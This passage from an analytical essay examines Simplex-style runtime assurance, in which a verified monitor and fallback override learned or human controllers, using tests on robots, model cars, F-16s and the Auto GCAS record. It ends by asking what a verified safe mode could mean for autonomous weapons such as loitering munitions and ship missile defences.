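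4. If the sequence fails, or the check takes too long, the monitor carries out the next command from the old sequence.

Mehmood and colleagues prove that this keeps the machine safe even if both controllers are wrong. Engineers supply a safe sequence at the start. After that, the monitor either replaces it with another safe sequence or runs its next command and keeps the rest, which is still safe. The proof therefore relies on the monitor and on the model it simulates.

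A second theorem shows that the untrusted controller keeps control throughout if its commands are always recoverable, the fallback finds a safe sequence whenever there is one, and the monitor accepts every safe sequence. Few real fallbacks will be that good, so the monitor will sometimes overrule recoverable commands. It returns control as soon as it accepts a new sequence. In a simulation of 12 robots crossing a circle, the monitor rejected the proposed commands 10 times, and all the robots still reached their targets without colliding.

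The F-16 experiments were also simulations. The aircraft started evenly spaced around a circle and tried to fly straight across it, so they would have met in the middle. The fallback was a set of neural networks based on ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system that the researchers had adapted from pairs of aircraft to larger groups. They compared these networks alone with the full architecture, whose monitor required the aircraft to stay 1,500 feet apart.

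| Aircraft | Closest approach with the neural networks alone | Closest approach with Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 ft |

With four aircraft, the networks alone were safe but turned the aircraft much further off course than necessary. The monitor let them fly straighter. With 15 aircraft, they circled the middle in a pattern like a roundabout, which nobody had programmed.

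The monitor in these simulations knew the state of every aircraft and had an exact model of how they would move. Mehmood and colleagues allowed for sensor errors and disturbances in a test with seven simpler robots, where the extra computation took about 2 milliseconds. The F-16 model was much slower to simulate. Their laptop simulated one aircraft about 55 times faster than real time, and the controllers chose new commands every two seconds. If the laptop simulated 15 aircraft one after another, it could simulate only about seven seconds of flight between commands, while crossing the circle takes nearly two minutes. Faster code and more processors would help. Without them, the aircraft would stay safe but might spend most of the flight following their stored plan.

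### Model cars and laboratory machines

Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, used one-tenth-scale racing cars to compare three controllers. One follows the centre line of the track, one steers for the widest gap, and one is a neural network that steers from camera images and was trained to copy the centre-line controller. Their monitor predicts everywhere the car could be during the next second under the proposed command. If any of those positions overlaps a wall, an obstacle or another car's predicted path, the monitor switches to a cautious gap-following controller limited to 0.3 m/s. The researchers did not verify this fallback, so the experiment tests the monitor but does not prove safety.

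Each controller ran in simulation for one minute at a time, five times in each of 12 settings with different speeds, numbers of cars and obstacles. The totals across those runs are as follows.

| Controller | Runs with a collision, no monitor | Runs with a collision, with monitor and fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Centre-line follower | 34 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Camera-based neural network | 41 of 60 | 12 of 60 |
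| Gap follower | 6 of 60 | 10 of 60 |

Runtime assurance prevented most of the network's collisions, but it made the gap follower worse. With runtime assurance, the gap follower crashed ten times, all at the lowest speed, where it had not crashed on its own. The monitor approved only about 17 per cent of the gap follower's commands in those runs, so the unverified fallback was probably driving most of the time, and even a good monitor can't make a car safe if the fallback crashes.

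The monitor also rejected many of the neural network's commands. At 0.5 m/s, it approved between 80 and 98 per cent of them, depending on the setting. At 1.5 m/s, it approved between 19 and 38 per cent, and a fallback limited to 0.3 m/s drove the race car the rest of the time. Musau and colleagues eliminated the remaining collisions by making the monitor look further ahead, but the fallback then drove considerably more.

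Uncertainty about the car had a similar effect. With an exact model and exact knowledge of the car's position, the network drove about 80 per cent of the time. When the monitor had to allow for errors of up to 30 per cent in the model, that fell to 45 per cent. When the car also had to estimate its position from its sensors, and the model could be wrong by 45 per cent, the network drove less than 2 per cent of the time. This is a problem for any machine whose behaviour engineers can't predict closely, because a monitor that allows for all the uncertainty may rarely leave the learned controller in control.

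The monitor ran fast enough on the small computer that the physical cars carry, missing its 25-millisecond deadline in at most 0.03 per cent of checks, averaged over each set of runs.

The 2025 paper *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* reports tests on a physical pendulum and rover. The network and the safety software run on the same chip, separated by a hypervisor, a program that divides the chip so that neither side can interfere with the other. On the pendulum, the monitor switches to the fallback when the state leaves an ellipsoid of the kind that Lyapunov functions provide. It returns control to the network only when the state is within about a third of the distance from the ellipsoid's centre to its edge. When a strong push unbalanced the pendulum, the fallback recovered it and the network regained control.

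However, the pendulum's monitor checks only the present state, not where the next command could take the pendulum. The researchers recognized that a guarantee would need this second check, but they left it out because the processor had little time to spare and the ellipsoid was much smaller than the true recoverable set. The omission never caused a failure in their experiments. So the pendulum is good evidence that the mechanism works on real hardware, but the usual proof doesn't cover it.

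The rover drove along a corridor about 20 metres long. Its monitor used only laser distance measurements, because the researchers considered camera images less trustworthy. The monitor capped the rover's speed as a wall or obstacle came nearer and stopped it at the closest range. A person then had to acknowledge the stop before the network could drive again. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor commanded a stop within a tenth of a second. They also simulated a cyberattack that doubled the network's speed commands. The rover began to weave, probably because the network had never driven that fast in training, but the monitor kept it within the speed caps and it finished the course without a stop.

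The corridor was only about two metres wide, so the researchers used smaller safety zones at the sides to avoid frequent false alarms. They describe individual runs and give no rate of reversion, so it is hard to judge how often the monitor would interrupt a longer mission. The networks were also tiny, and the pendulum's had only 769 parameters. For much larger models that interpret images and language, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, a research agenda with no experiments, proposes that the model should describe the scene in a form other software can check, and should not control the machine directly.

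### Learned agents in an F-16

The best-known flight tests of learned controllers come from Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme that the US defence research agency DARPA began in 2019. According to DARPA (2023), the programme's winning agent beat an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator in August 2020. The programme then moved to the X-62A VISTA, an F-16 that the Air Force had modified so that test software could fly it. Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024) reports that the aircraft made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023. AVweb's *DARPA Teaches AI How To Dogfight* reports that these included close combat manoeuvres against an F-16 with a human pilot, at 1,200 mph and less than half a mile apart.

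The aircraft already had a form of runtime assurance, which its engineers had proven in the late 1990s for other experimental software. The Air Current describes a system of "safety trips" that monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, a trip disconnects the experimental controller, stabilizes the aircraft and transfers control to a safety pilot on board. The pilots could also disconnect the agent themselves. Bill Gray, the test pilot school's chief test pilot, told The Air Current that every test had been "low risk", meaning no more dangerous than normal F-16 flying.

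This arrangement resembles Simplex, except that the fallback ends with a person flying the aircraft. It also made frequent software changes practical, as Simplex is meant to do. The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the 21 flights, according to The Aviationist's *AI Flew X-62 VISTA During Simulated Dogfight Against Manned F-16* (2024). That pace would be hard to sustain if engineers had to prove each new version safe before it flew.

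Edwards Air Force Base says the safety pilots did not have to use their switch during the dogfights, and Defense News reports that they never had to take over flying. This is encouraging evidence about the agents but weak evidence about the safety trips, because a fallback gets little testing when nobody needs it. Even if none of the 21 flights required a takeover, the true rate could be as high as about 13 per cent of flights at the 95 per cent confidence level. The agents also kept changing, so the flights didn't all test the same controller.

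Officials also declined to say how often the agent had won, so outsiders can't tell how much the safety limits reduced its performance. ADBR quoted Ryan Hefron, DARPA's programme manager, as reporting no major problems but some differences between the flights and the simulations. Such differences are normal, but they are a reason to be cautious about results obtained only in simulation, such as those for 15 F-16s.

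A later experiment on the same aircraft tested the safety system much harder. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes 14 test scenarios in five flights, with limits on altitude, g-forces and the area the aircraft could fly in. The untrusted controller was a human pilot. The system enforced the limits every time, including in tests where the pilot deliberately tried to break them.

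Like other monitors that compute reachability online, it repeatedly simulates its fallback, here a backup manoeuvre such as returning to level flight. It reduces the result to a single margin:

*h*_I(*x*) is the smaller of (a) the least margin to any limit along the predicted path and (b) the margin by which the path ends inside a region known to be safe indefinitely.

As this margin shrinks towards zero, the system gradually blends the backup manoeuvre into the pilot's commands. A number between 0 and 1 sets the mixture, from full pilot control at 0 to the backup manoeuvre alone at 1. The system can take control away from the pilot, as a Simplex monitor does, but without a sudden switch.

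Singletary and colleagues intend the method for AI controllers too, but these flights tested it only with a human pilot. A neural network could fail in ways that a human pilot can't, for instance by reversing its commands many times a second. The learned controller in the dogfights didn't need rescuing, and the safety system in the later flights repeatedly intervened against a human, so neither set of flights tested whether an automatic fallback could recover a fighter from a learned controller's mistake with nobody on board to help.

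Smaller aircraft make such tests cheaper. Ancel et al. (2024) describe NASA flight tests for drones in cities, in which the safety software runs independently of an unassured autopilot and can start an emergency response automatically or through a pilot. Less is publicly known about the monitors on armed drones. In the BAE Systems Bofors demonstration, a pilot was on standby, but it is unclear whether any automatic system would have acted first.

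## What does the F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system show?

Auto GCAS has flown in ordinary fighter squadrons since 2014 and has pulled aircraft out of dives after the pilot blacked out. That makes it better evidence about automatic takeovers than most experiments with rovers and model cars, though it addresses a narrower danger. Engineers built it to prevent controlled flight into terrain, in which a working aircraft hits the ground because the pilot has blacked out, become disoriented or fixated on a target.

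US Air Force F-16s had 34 of these accidents between 1992 and 2004, with 24 deaths, according to DefenceTalk's *Partnership refines, integrates life-saving auto collision avoidance technology* (2012). Lockheed Martin's *Saving the Good Guys with Auto GCAS Technology* attributes 26 per cent of aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths to them. Weber (2024) repeats both figures in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, written for the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), which developed the system with Lockheed Martin and NASA. Another AFRL article gives the same share of deaths but puts the share of F-16 losses at roughly half. The two estimates of losses may cover different years. The share of deaths is higher than either, presumably because pilots who haven't noticed the ground don't try to eject, as they can when an engine fails.

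Shapiro reports in *Point of Recovery* that the system worked by the early 1990s, long before the Air Force used it, but accident data did not seem to justify it and the programme stopped. In 2003 Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, reviewed the data and found that they included crashes but not hours flown. After adding the hours, he concluded that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft occurred because pilots reacted too late or were incapacitated, and that few resulted from combat or mechanical failure. He estimated that each dollar spent on Auto GCAS would save $65 worth of aircraft. A defence secretary's order to cut military accidents by 75 per cent also helped to revive the programme.

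### How the recovery works

1. The aircraft's navigation equipment, including GPS, supplies its position, altitude and motion.
2. The software looks up the surrounding ground in a digital terrain database on board and builds a profile of the heights ahead.
3. It continually predicts the path that the aircraft would follow through a recovery.
4. At the instant that path touches the terrain profile, an autopilot takes control, rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g, or five times the force of gravity.
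5. The pull continues until the aircraft is sure to clear the terrain. The pilot then gets control back.

The pilot can end the recovery at any time. A pilot who is conscious but disoriented can also start one manually with the Pilot Activated Recovery System. Shapiro adds that Auto GCAS prompts the pilot before taking over but does not need a response.

The prediction in step 3 has to include the recovery itself. If the software only extended the aircraft's present course, every dive at a target would end in the ground and trigger a pull-up. Some school physics gives a rough idea of when the recovery has to start. An aircraft diving at speed *v* and angle θ, which pulls up at *n* times gravity without changing speed, loses a height of about

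Δ*h* = *vt* sin θ + (*v*²/*g*) ln[(*n* − cos θ)/(*n* − 1)]

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *t* is the time the aircraft needs to roll upright and build up the pull. At 650 knots in a 55-degree dive, a 5 g pull takes about 3,800 feet, plus 900 feet for every second of *t*. A 4 g pull would take about 5,000 feet, so the system would have to step in more than a second earlier. At 8 g the figure is only 2,200 feet.

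In Simplex terms, Auto GCAS triggers at the edge of the recoverable set for its 5 g fallback. The viability kernel is larger, because an alert pilot who can stand 8 g could wait nearly two seconds longer and still miss the ground. At some heights, therefore, Auto GCAS must act to save an unconscious pilot, but a very good pilot might feel that it had interfered.

*Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) sets a stricter standard for avoiding nuisance activations. The recovery should use the strongest command the aircraft allows, and its lowest point should just reach the edge of a fixed keep-out zone above the ground. If its lowest point is higher, the recovery started too soon. A 5 g pull is gentler than an F-16 can manage, perhaps because the pilot may be unconscious.

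### Why preventing crashes comes third

The designers ranked three requirements, and preventing collisions came last. Shapiro gives them as follows.

1. *Do no harm.* The system must not make the aircraft depart from controlled flight, exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot, or put either in a dangerous situation.
2. *Do not interfere.* It must stay in the background while the pilot flies low, attacks ground targets, manoeuvres in air combat or flies in close formation.
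3. *Prevent collisions.* It must automatically manoeuvre the aircraft to avoid the ground.

*Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) points out that the system's primary task, preventing ground collisions, ranks below not interfering with the pilot. Auto GCAS therefore manoeuvres only after the point at which a human pilot would have done so. Starting the recovery earlier would leave more height in case the terrain data were wrong or the aircraft responded slowly, but the designers gave up some of that margin so that pilots could fly low and attack without interruption.

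The top requirement also limits when the system may act. In the detailed requirements that Hobbs and colleagues list, Auto GCAS must not start a recovery during aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is too slow, when its nose is so high relative to the airflow that a pull-up might cause a loss of control, or when a subsystem it depends on has failed. Under "do not interfere", it must not act during landings, and the pilot must be able to choose the level of protection or turn the system off. An aircraft could hit the ground in any of these situations without Auto GCAS having broken a requirement.

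I think the ranking is sensible for a fighter. A hard roll and pull-up beside a tanker could kill two crews, and automatic interventions in other aircraft have done harm. But the ranking depends on having a pilot who is nearly always right.

### An unconscious student over Arizona

On 5 May 2016 a student from an allied air force was practising air combat near his instructor, Major Luke O'Sullivan, each alone in an F-16. The student, call sign Ocho, pulled more than 8 g in a turn. Narrowing vision usually warns pilots that they are about to lose consciousness, but he told Thuloweit, in *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, that this time he had no warning. *In the Seat With AGCAS* (Jaros, 2016) gives most of the sequence of events, and Shapiro gives the lowest altitude.

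| Approximate time after blackout | Altitude | Speed | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 17,000 ft | – | Ocho lost consciousness in the turn |
| 22 s | 12,320 ft | 587 knots | Nose almost 50 degrees down; O'Sullivan called "2 recover" |
| 24 s | 10,800 ft | 613 knots | Dive at 55 degrees; second call |
| Just under 26 s | 8,760 ft | 652 knots | Third call; Auto GCAS began the recovery |
| About half a minute | Under 4,400 ft | – | The aircraft levelled off |

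The altitudes are probably above sea level, in which case the aircraft was closer to the ground than those figures. By the end of the dive the aircraft was losing about 1,000 feet a second. The recovery took at least another 4,360 feet, roughly the result of the formula for a 5 g pull with a little over half a second to roll upright.

Ocho woke to his instructor's voice, was confused for about a second, then saw the ground and pulled. The automatic recovery had already started, and Lockheed Martin describes him as adding to the pull, so he may have made the recovery tighter than the autopilot would have. It's hard to be certain that he would have died without Auto GCAS, but the aircraft lost 1,000 feet during his second of confusion, and he would have had to work out which way was up before pulling. At the time, O'Sullivan couldn't tell whether the student or the software had saved the aircraft.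 They found out afterwards from the recording of the pilot's display.

O'Sullivan noticed the danger about four seconds before Auto GCAS acted, but he had no way to fly the other aircraft. If he could have started a recovery by remote control at his first call, the jet would have levelled off thousands of feet higher. Auto GCAS waited by design, and its advantage that day was its direct connection to the flight controls.

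An observer doesn't always notice in time that a pilot is in trouble. On 4 April 2018 a pilot of the Thunderbirds, the U.S. Air Force's display team, blacked out during practice in Nevada. He had spent about 22 seconds upside down, which lowered his tolerance for the 8.56 g he reached in the next manoeuvre. The Air Force's *United States Air Force Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* records that he stopped making deliberate control inputs at 10:29:04, about 3,500 feet above the ground, with the nose 68 degrees down. Under the F-16's dive recovery procedures, a safe recovery from that angle had to start by 2,300 feet. At its rate of descent, the aircraft reached that height in about two seconds. The pilot began to regain consciousness about a second before impact. The range safety officer radioed "4, recover" just as the aircraft hit the ground.

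*Nellis F-16 Thunderbird crash* (Hopefulflyer389, raimius and precontact, 2018), a thread on a military pilots' forum, discusses whether the system could have helped. It quotes an Air Force statement that the team's F-16s did not have Auto GCAS, although the Air Force planned to install it. In 2012 the Air Force had expected to equip all F-16s of that type by spring 2014. Two seconds should have been enough for Auto GCAS, which doesn't need the time a pilot takes to notice and decide. But one forum member doubted that the team would want software that might level the wings and pull up during a display in very close formation, and the system would not have helped if the team had switched it off for displays.

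### The record since 2014

Shapiro reports that AFRL's test programme, which ended in autumn 2010, made 1,670 automatic recoveries in 103 flights without a failure. DefenceTalk reports more than 2,000 recoveries for the project, possibly because it includes those that pilots started by hand. With no failures in 1,670 attempts, the true failure rate under the same conditions is probably below about one in 550. Conditions in service differ, though, because test teams choose their manoeuvres and check their equipment first.

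The U.S. Air Force began installing the system in 2013 and put it into service in autumn 2014. By 2016, more than 600 F-16s had it. The F-35 received it in 2019, and the manufacturer expects it to protect more than 3,200 F-35s eventually. The Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) describes the F-16 version as still expanding and receiving upgrades. Maariv's *עסקה בעשרות מיליוני דולרים* (2026) reports that Israel has signed a contract worth tens of millions of dollars for a system of this kind on its F-16s.

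Sources give different numbers of saves, mostly because the number has grown. Thuloweit reported that the system had saved four pilots by August 2016, in training and combat. AFRL later counted 10 aircraft and 11 pilots, with the most recent confirmed save in July 2020. This count, published before summer 2022, is the latest with a clear date. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, an undated fact sheet, gives a count of 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's count, also undated, is 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Some of the text around it dates from before mid-2019, but the count must be newer because it is higher than AFRL's for July 2020. All 12 aircraft are F-16s, and one presumably had two people on board.

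In 2012 the Air Force predicted that Auto GCAS would save 10 people and 14 aircraft over the remaining life of the F-16. The system passed the first figure within about six years, saving eleven pilots between September 2014 and July 2020. That is about 1.9 a year, and F-16 crashes of this kind killed about 1.8 people a year between 1992 and 2004. The two rates would be similar if the system were preventing most of the fatal crashes, but the comparison is crude because the number of hours flown may have changed and many F-16s did not have the system. Mapes's objection to the old accident data applies here too, because a count of saves needs a denominator, in this case the number of times an equipped aircraft was about to hit the ground.

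AFRL claims that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 per cent of these crashes. Kevin Price, a retired F-16 pilot who works on the technology there, said it had "essentially solved" ground collisions for the Air Force F-16s that carry it. Both claims come from the organization that developed the system. They may well be right, but a count of saves can't establish them.

### Could an equipped aircraft still hit the ground?

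It is hard to find a clear public case of an F-16 hitting the ground despite a working Auto GCAS. The Thunderbird crash doesn't count, because the aircraft lacked the system. In December 2014, just after Auto GCAS entered service, an F-16 pilot in the Middle East flew into the ground. A U.S. Air Force investigation concluded that he hadn't noticed his descent. He had deliberately gone below the minimum safe altitude, which left him less time to notice. It is unclear whether his aircraft had Auto GCAS.

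A crash in May 2023 would be more informative if the aircraft did have the collision avoidance system. According to the U.S. Air Force, the F-16 lost part of its electrical power in cloud about 11 seconds after take-off. Its instruments then displayed a false horizon without indicating a failure. The pilot became disoriented, descended too low to recover, and ejected safely.

If Auto GCAS's failure checks detect such a fault, the system must not intervene, which leaves the pilot with false instruments and no automatic protection. If the checks miss the fault, the system may roll the aircraft into a steep bank that the false data indicate is upright, and then pull. An undetected fault of this kind violates the Simplex proof's assumption about the monitor's state estimate. An independent sensor could help, provided that it doesn't rely on the same power supply.

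### What pilots think of it

Jaros, a retired F-16 pilot with more than 2,000 hours in F-16s and T-38 trainers, interviewed current and former colleagues and had "yet to meet one who didn't like the system". One thought that four friends would still be alive if the Air Force had fielded it five years earlier. The conversations were informal, Jaros gives no count of the pilots he asked, and several of them had helped test the system. His article also commemorates pilots who died in such crashes, and a pilot who found Auto GCAS merely annoying might not have said so. A better measure would be how often pilots switch the system off or cancel a recovery. The system's requirements include recording data about every activation, so the Air Force may have some of these figures.

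One interviewee, a pilot from the 422nd, a test squadron, told Jaros that its pilots had experienced three nuisance fly-ups in 1,000 flying hours. Assuming 600 aircraft each fly 200 hours a year, that rate would produce 360 nuisance fly-ups annually, against fewer than two saves. Test pilots probably fly stranger manoeuvres than most, so the true ratio of nuisance fly-ups to saves may be much lower than 200 to one. Even so, most activations could be false alarms, although pilots praise the system.

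Pilots can tolerate nuisance fly-ups because each one usually lasts a few seconds and they can cancel it with a switch. They would probably have been less enthusiastic about the system if each fly-up had left the aircraft circling until someone on the ground cleared it to continue. A human halt on a weapon imposes that kind of delay, so it would need a much lower false alarm rate to be equally tolerable.

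Many early complaints were about strafing, in which a pilot dives and fires a gun at a target on the ground. According to the same test pilot, an attack at the recommended speed and angle causes no trouble. The system triggers a fly-up if the dive is slow and shallow, or steep and faster than 500 knots. Rising ground behind the target caused one fly-up during a strafing run. But strafing also kills pilots. Captain George Houghton, whom Jaros commemorates, died in 2009 when he didn't pull up from a night strafing pass. Designers can't end these complaints by switching the system off during attacks, because it would then fail to protect some of the pilots who need it most.

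Engineers have kept adjusting the collision avoidance system. Between 2010 and 2012 they changed its predictions, recoveries, height buffers and pilot controls to protect pilots in more situations and reduce nuisance activations. In 2016 the test squadron at Edwards Air Force Base was still testing fixes for problems that had come up in service.

### How far does the comparison with a weapon go?

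Auto GCAS has the parts of a Simplex architecture. Singletary and colleagues describe such collision avoidance systems as supervisors that intervene only when safety is in danger. The monitor doesn't depend on why the pilot is failing, so it works equally well whether the pilot has fainted or is staring at a target. This is good evidence for treating the untrusted controller as a black box.

Auto GCAS is weaker evidence about learned controllers. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* notes that Auto GCAS contains no machine learning, and the controller it overrides is a trained person who rarely flies at the ground. A neural network might approach the limit many times an hour, as some of the model cars did, which would make the late trigger and short interventions much riskier.

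The more important difference is that the pilot can cancel the recovery. In Simplex terms, the untrusted controller can turn off the fallback. If a neural network could do that, the safety proof would no longer hold, because the network might turn off the fallback just when it was needed. The override works in an F-16 because an unconscious pilot can't use it, and a conscious one usually has information that the software lacks. The rule about failed subsystems also depends on trusting the pilot, since Auto GCAS leaves the pilot in charge when it can't rely on its data. A weapon built to the same rule would leave the targeting software in charge whenever the monitor failed, which is roughly when one would want the weapon to stop.

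The ground is also unusually easy to avoid, because it stays still and surveyors can map it years in advance. Other aircraft are harder to avoid, as AFRL found when it tried to extend the system to mid-air collisions. The extended system, Auto ICAS, did well in flight tests in 2017, but to protect a pilot in every direction it needs other aircraft to transmit their position, speed and altitude over a fast, encrypted data link. Several years later, AFRL reported that the F-16 still had no suitable link and that the F-35 would probably face the same obstacle. Auto ICAS has this problem even with friendly aircraft, whose pilots also want to avoid a collision. Civilians near a target don't transmit their positions to a weapon, and an enemy has good reason to conceal or fake whatever the weapon's sensors detect.

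The pilot, the Air Force and the people below also all want Auto GCAS to keep the aircraft from hitting the ground, so engineers could specify that goal as a height above terrain and argue only about timing. There is no similar agreement about when a weapon should abandon an attack. Breaking off may spare a family whose vehicle was mistaken for a target, or it may leave soldiers without the support they asked for, and the weapon's flight path may be the same in both cases.

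Suppose an F-16 pilot dives to strafe a truck that he has mistaken for a military one. If he flies the attack at the recommended speed and angle, Auto GCAS does not intervene. If he dives too steeply, it pulls the aircraft up and returns control to him a few seconds later, and he can look at the truck again before deciding whether to make another pass. On an autonomous weapon, a system that worked the same way would return control to the software that picked the truck.

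## What would a verified safe mode be for a weapon?

When Auto GCAS hands an F-16 back to its pilot, the aircraft is upright and clear of the ground, and almost everyone would agree that it is safe. Weapons have no equally obvious safe state. Once the monitor has taken control from the targeting software, the fallback controller could make the weapon circle, land, disarm its warhead, blow itself up or stop firing. Any of these could lead to deaths, and many weapons can do only one or two of them.

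Engineers have to define the weapon's safe set before they can prove anything about the fallback. Sensors can check only some of the properties people want a weapon to have.

### What a monitor can measure

A monitor on a loitering munition can compare the munition's position with a map and read its altitude, battery charge and time since launch. It can also check whether the radio link works and whether the warhead is armed. Limits on any of these can define the safe set. For a 30-minute time limit, the function φ is 30 minus the minutes since launch. A sensor may give a wrong reading, but a better instrument could detect the error.

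Militaries already limit weapons in this way. The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires enough testing to give confidence that an autonomous weapon will complete its engagements within a time and area that match its commander's intentions. If the weapon can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing. The directive therefore allows either an automatic stop or something close to a human halt. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) studies 24 types of loitering munition and recommends that states control how long and over what area such weapons can operate.

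A monitor could end the attack whenever the radio link fails, but an enemy could then stop the weapon by jamming the link. Some designers seem to have responded by doing without a link. Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* describes a Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. It carried cameras and an Nvidia chip but apparently had no antenna for communicating with an operator. Without one, nobody could have recalled the drone, so any safe mode would have had to be on board.

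Other properties need judgment. The *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines* (1996), known as Amended Protocol II of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, contains examples of both kinds. Its technical annex sets failure rates and time limits in days. Its general rules prohibit placing a mine where the expected civilian harm "would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The protocol also defines a military objective partly by whether destroying it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A bridge might stop meeting that definition once the enemy's last column has crossed, although it looks the same to a camera.

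A proof about a weapon's measurable properties doesn't establish anything about those its monitor can't measure. Suppose engineers have proved that a drone stays inside a set area and never attacks more than 30 minutes after launch. On two missions, it flies the same path and destroys a truck at the same place and time, but the truck carries soldiers on the first mission and refugees on the second. The monitor's measurements are identical, so if the theorem holds for the first mission, it also holds for the second. It can't imply that the target was a military objective, because it would imply the same about the refugees' truck. Tighter limits or a better wind model would not change that.

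Engineers could try a measurable substitute, such as the vision model's confidence that it has found a military vehicle. A monitor can check whether this confidence is above 0.95, and a proof can show that the drone never attacks when the confidence is lower. But the confidence is only an output of the model, so if the model gives a farm tractor 0.97, the drone may attack the tractor without violating the proven property.

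Measurable limits can protect civilians. A drone with a disarmed warhead won't blow up refugees. A boundary can also preserve a judgment someone has already made. If a commander has good reason to think that a stretch of sea will contain only enemy warships until noon, a proof that the weapon will stay there and stop by noon is valuable. Its value depends on how quickly ships move in and out, so the boundary also needs a time limit.

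### Four weapons that might have to stop

Engineers also need a fallback that the weapon can physically carry out.

| Weapon | Candidate safe mode | Is it physically available? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loitering munition low on fuel | Return and land, or disarm and crash in a chosen area | Only with landing equipment and enough charge, or a way to disarm | A lost target, perhaps a lost munition, and explosives near the launch crew or in a field |
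| Missile already released | Turn away, disarm or self-destruct | Only if designers built it in, and not in the last moments | Debris or an unexploded warhead lands somewhere else |
| Ship's missile defence | Hold fire | Yes | An incoming missile may hit the crew within seconds |
| Stationary sentry gun | Stop firing and lock the barrel | Yes, unless the mechanism jams | A gap in the defences |

A loitering munition can circle while a person decides what to do, but only until its battery runs out, so the safe mode can't consist only of circling. *Switchblade 600*, a product page from the manufacturer AeroVironment, lists an endurance of more than 40 minutes and a cruising speed of 104 km/h for that munition. A similar munition that could land and had exactly 40 minutes of endurance would be about 35 km away after flying straight out for 20 minutes, with just enough charge to return. If it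 reached its target area after 25 minutes and a monitor halted it there, the supervisor would have 15 minutes to decide before the munition came down somewhere nearby.

Early loitering munitions destroyed themselves if they found no target, according to StrategyPage's *Suicide Attacks No Longer Mandatory* (2017), but the Israeli SkyStriker can fly back and land with a parachute and airbag. Its battery lasts up to two hours. Engineers could plausibly verify a fallback that flies such a weapon home. A monitor would compare the remaining charge with the distance home and trigger the fallback while the weapon could still get back against the strongest expected headwind. At an airspeed of 100 km/h, flying 50 km home takes 30 minutes in still air and 43 minutes against a 30 km/h wind. The weapon would land near its own crew with a 5 or 10 kg warhead, so they would need to trust the mechanism that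 disarms it.

A munition that can't land could disarm itself and crash in an area that planners had picked because they expected it to be empty. The monitor can verify that the weapon reaches that area, but the planners may have been wrong about whether anyone would be there.

Operators can still abort some attacks after the weapon has begun its final attack, though they have less time to do so. The Aviationist's *Let's Talk About The Israel Air Industries Loitering Munitions* (2022) explains that the operator of an Israeli Harop can call off the dive if the target no longer meets the conditions for attack, and can use the same munition again during its nine-hour loiter time. StrategyPage reports that SkyStriker's operator can abort as late as two seconds before impact. Bode and Watts find that manufacturers advertise most existing loitering munitions as having an abort function, but this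 doesn't show how well the function works in battle. They also complain that public data reveal little about the quality of human control.

An onboard monitor could trigger the same abort without a radio link if the munition left its area or ran out of time. But those checks would not detect a bus pulling up beside the target, which might lead a Harop operator to abort.

The faster a weapon flies, the less an abort can achieve. SkyStriker covers about 100 metres in two seconds at its top speed of 185 km/h, while a missile at 300 m/s covers 600. If that missile turns aside at 10 g, it can shift its path by about 200 metres in two seconds but only about 12 metres in half a second. An abort just before impact may therefore not save people near the target, and an earlier one might send the missile into a house 200 metres away.

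A fast missile can still do damage after its warhead is disarmed. A 600 kg missile that hits the ground at 300 m/s releases as much energy as about 6 kg of TNT, and any remaining fuel may burn. Destroying the missile in the air stops it from arriving whole but scatters debris. Israel's Delilah, which can't land, destroys itself if its operator aborts the mission.

Many missiles rely on decisions made before launch. The Department of Defense classes "fire and forget" missiles as semi-autonomous if crews use them in a way that makes it likely that only the chosen targets will be within range of the seeker (the missile's target sensor) when it switches on. This precaution may work well, but it does not protect a bus that drives into range after launch.

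### Holding fire on a ship

A ship's missile defence can hold fire at any moment, but holding fire is not a safe state for the crew when a missile is approaching. A radar 20 metres above the sea can first detect a missile flying 3 metres above the water at roughly 25 km. From that distance, the missile arrives in about 83 seconds at 300 m/s, a little below the speed of sound, or in about 28 seconds at 900 m/s.

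The time for a human decision is shorter still, because an interceptor needs time to reach the missile. The table below shows how many interceptors the ship could fire if it launched each one as soon as the last had missed. The calculation assumes that interceptors average 900 m/s, that the ship detects a miss at once, and that it must destroy the missile at least 3 km from the ship.

| Delay before the first launch | Attempts against a missile at 300 m/s | Attempts against a missile at 900 m/s |
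|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 3 |
| 10 s | 6 | 2 |
| 20 s | 6 | 1 |
| 30 s | 5 | None, the missile has already arrived |

A 20-second human halt takes away one of the ship's seven attempts to intercept the slower missile and two of its three against the faster one. A real ship could fire several interceptors together, and might not have seven to spare, but the same halt can still do little harm against one missile and be disastrous against another.

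The radar contact might be an airliner, in which case holding fire protects the passengers, but if it is a missile, firing protects the crew. If the monitor can't tell which it is, no command is certain to protect both groups, and the ship is outside the recoverable set of any controller that relies on the same information. An enemy can put the ship in this position by launching a missile, and the Simplex proof then no longer applies.

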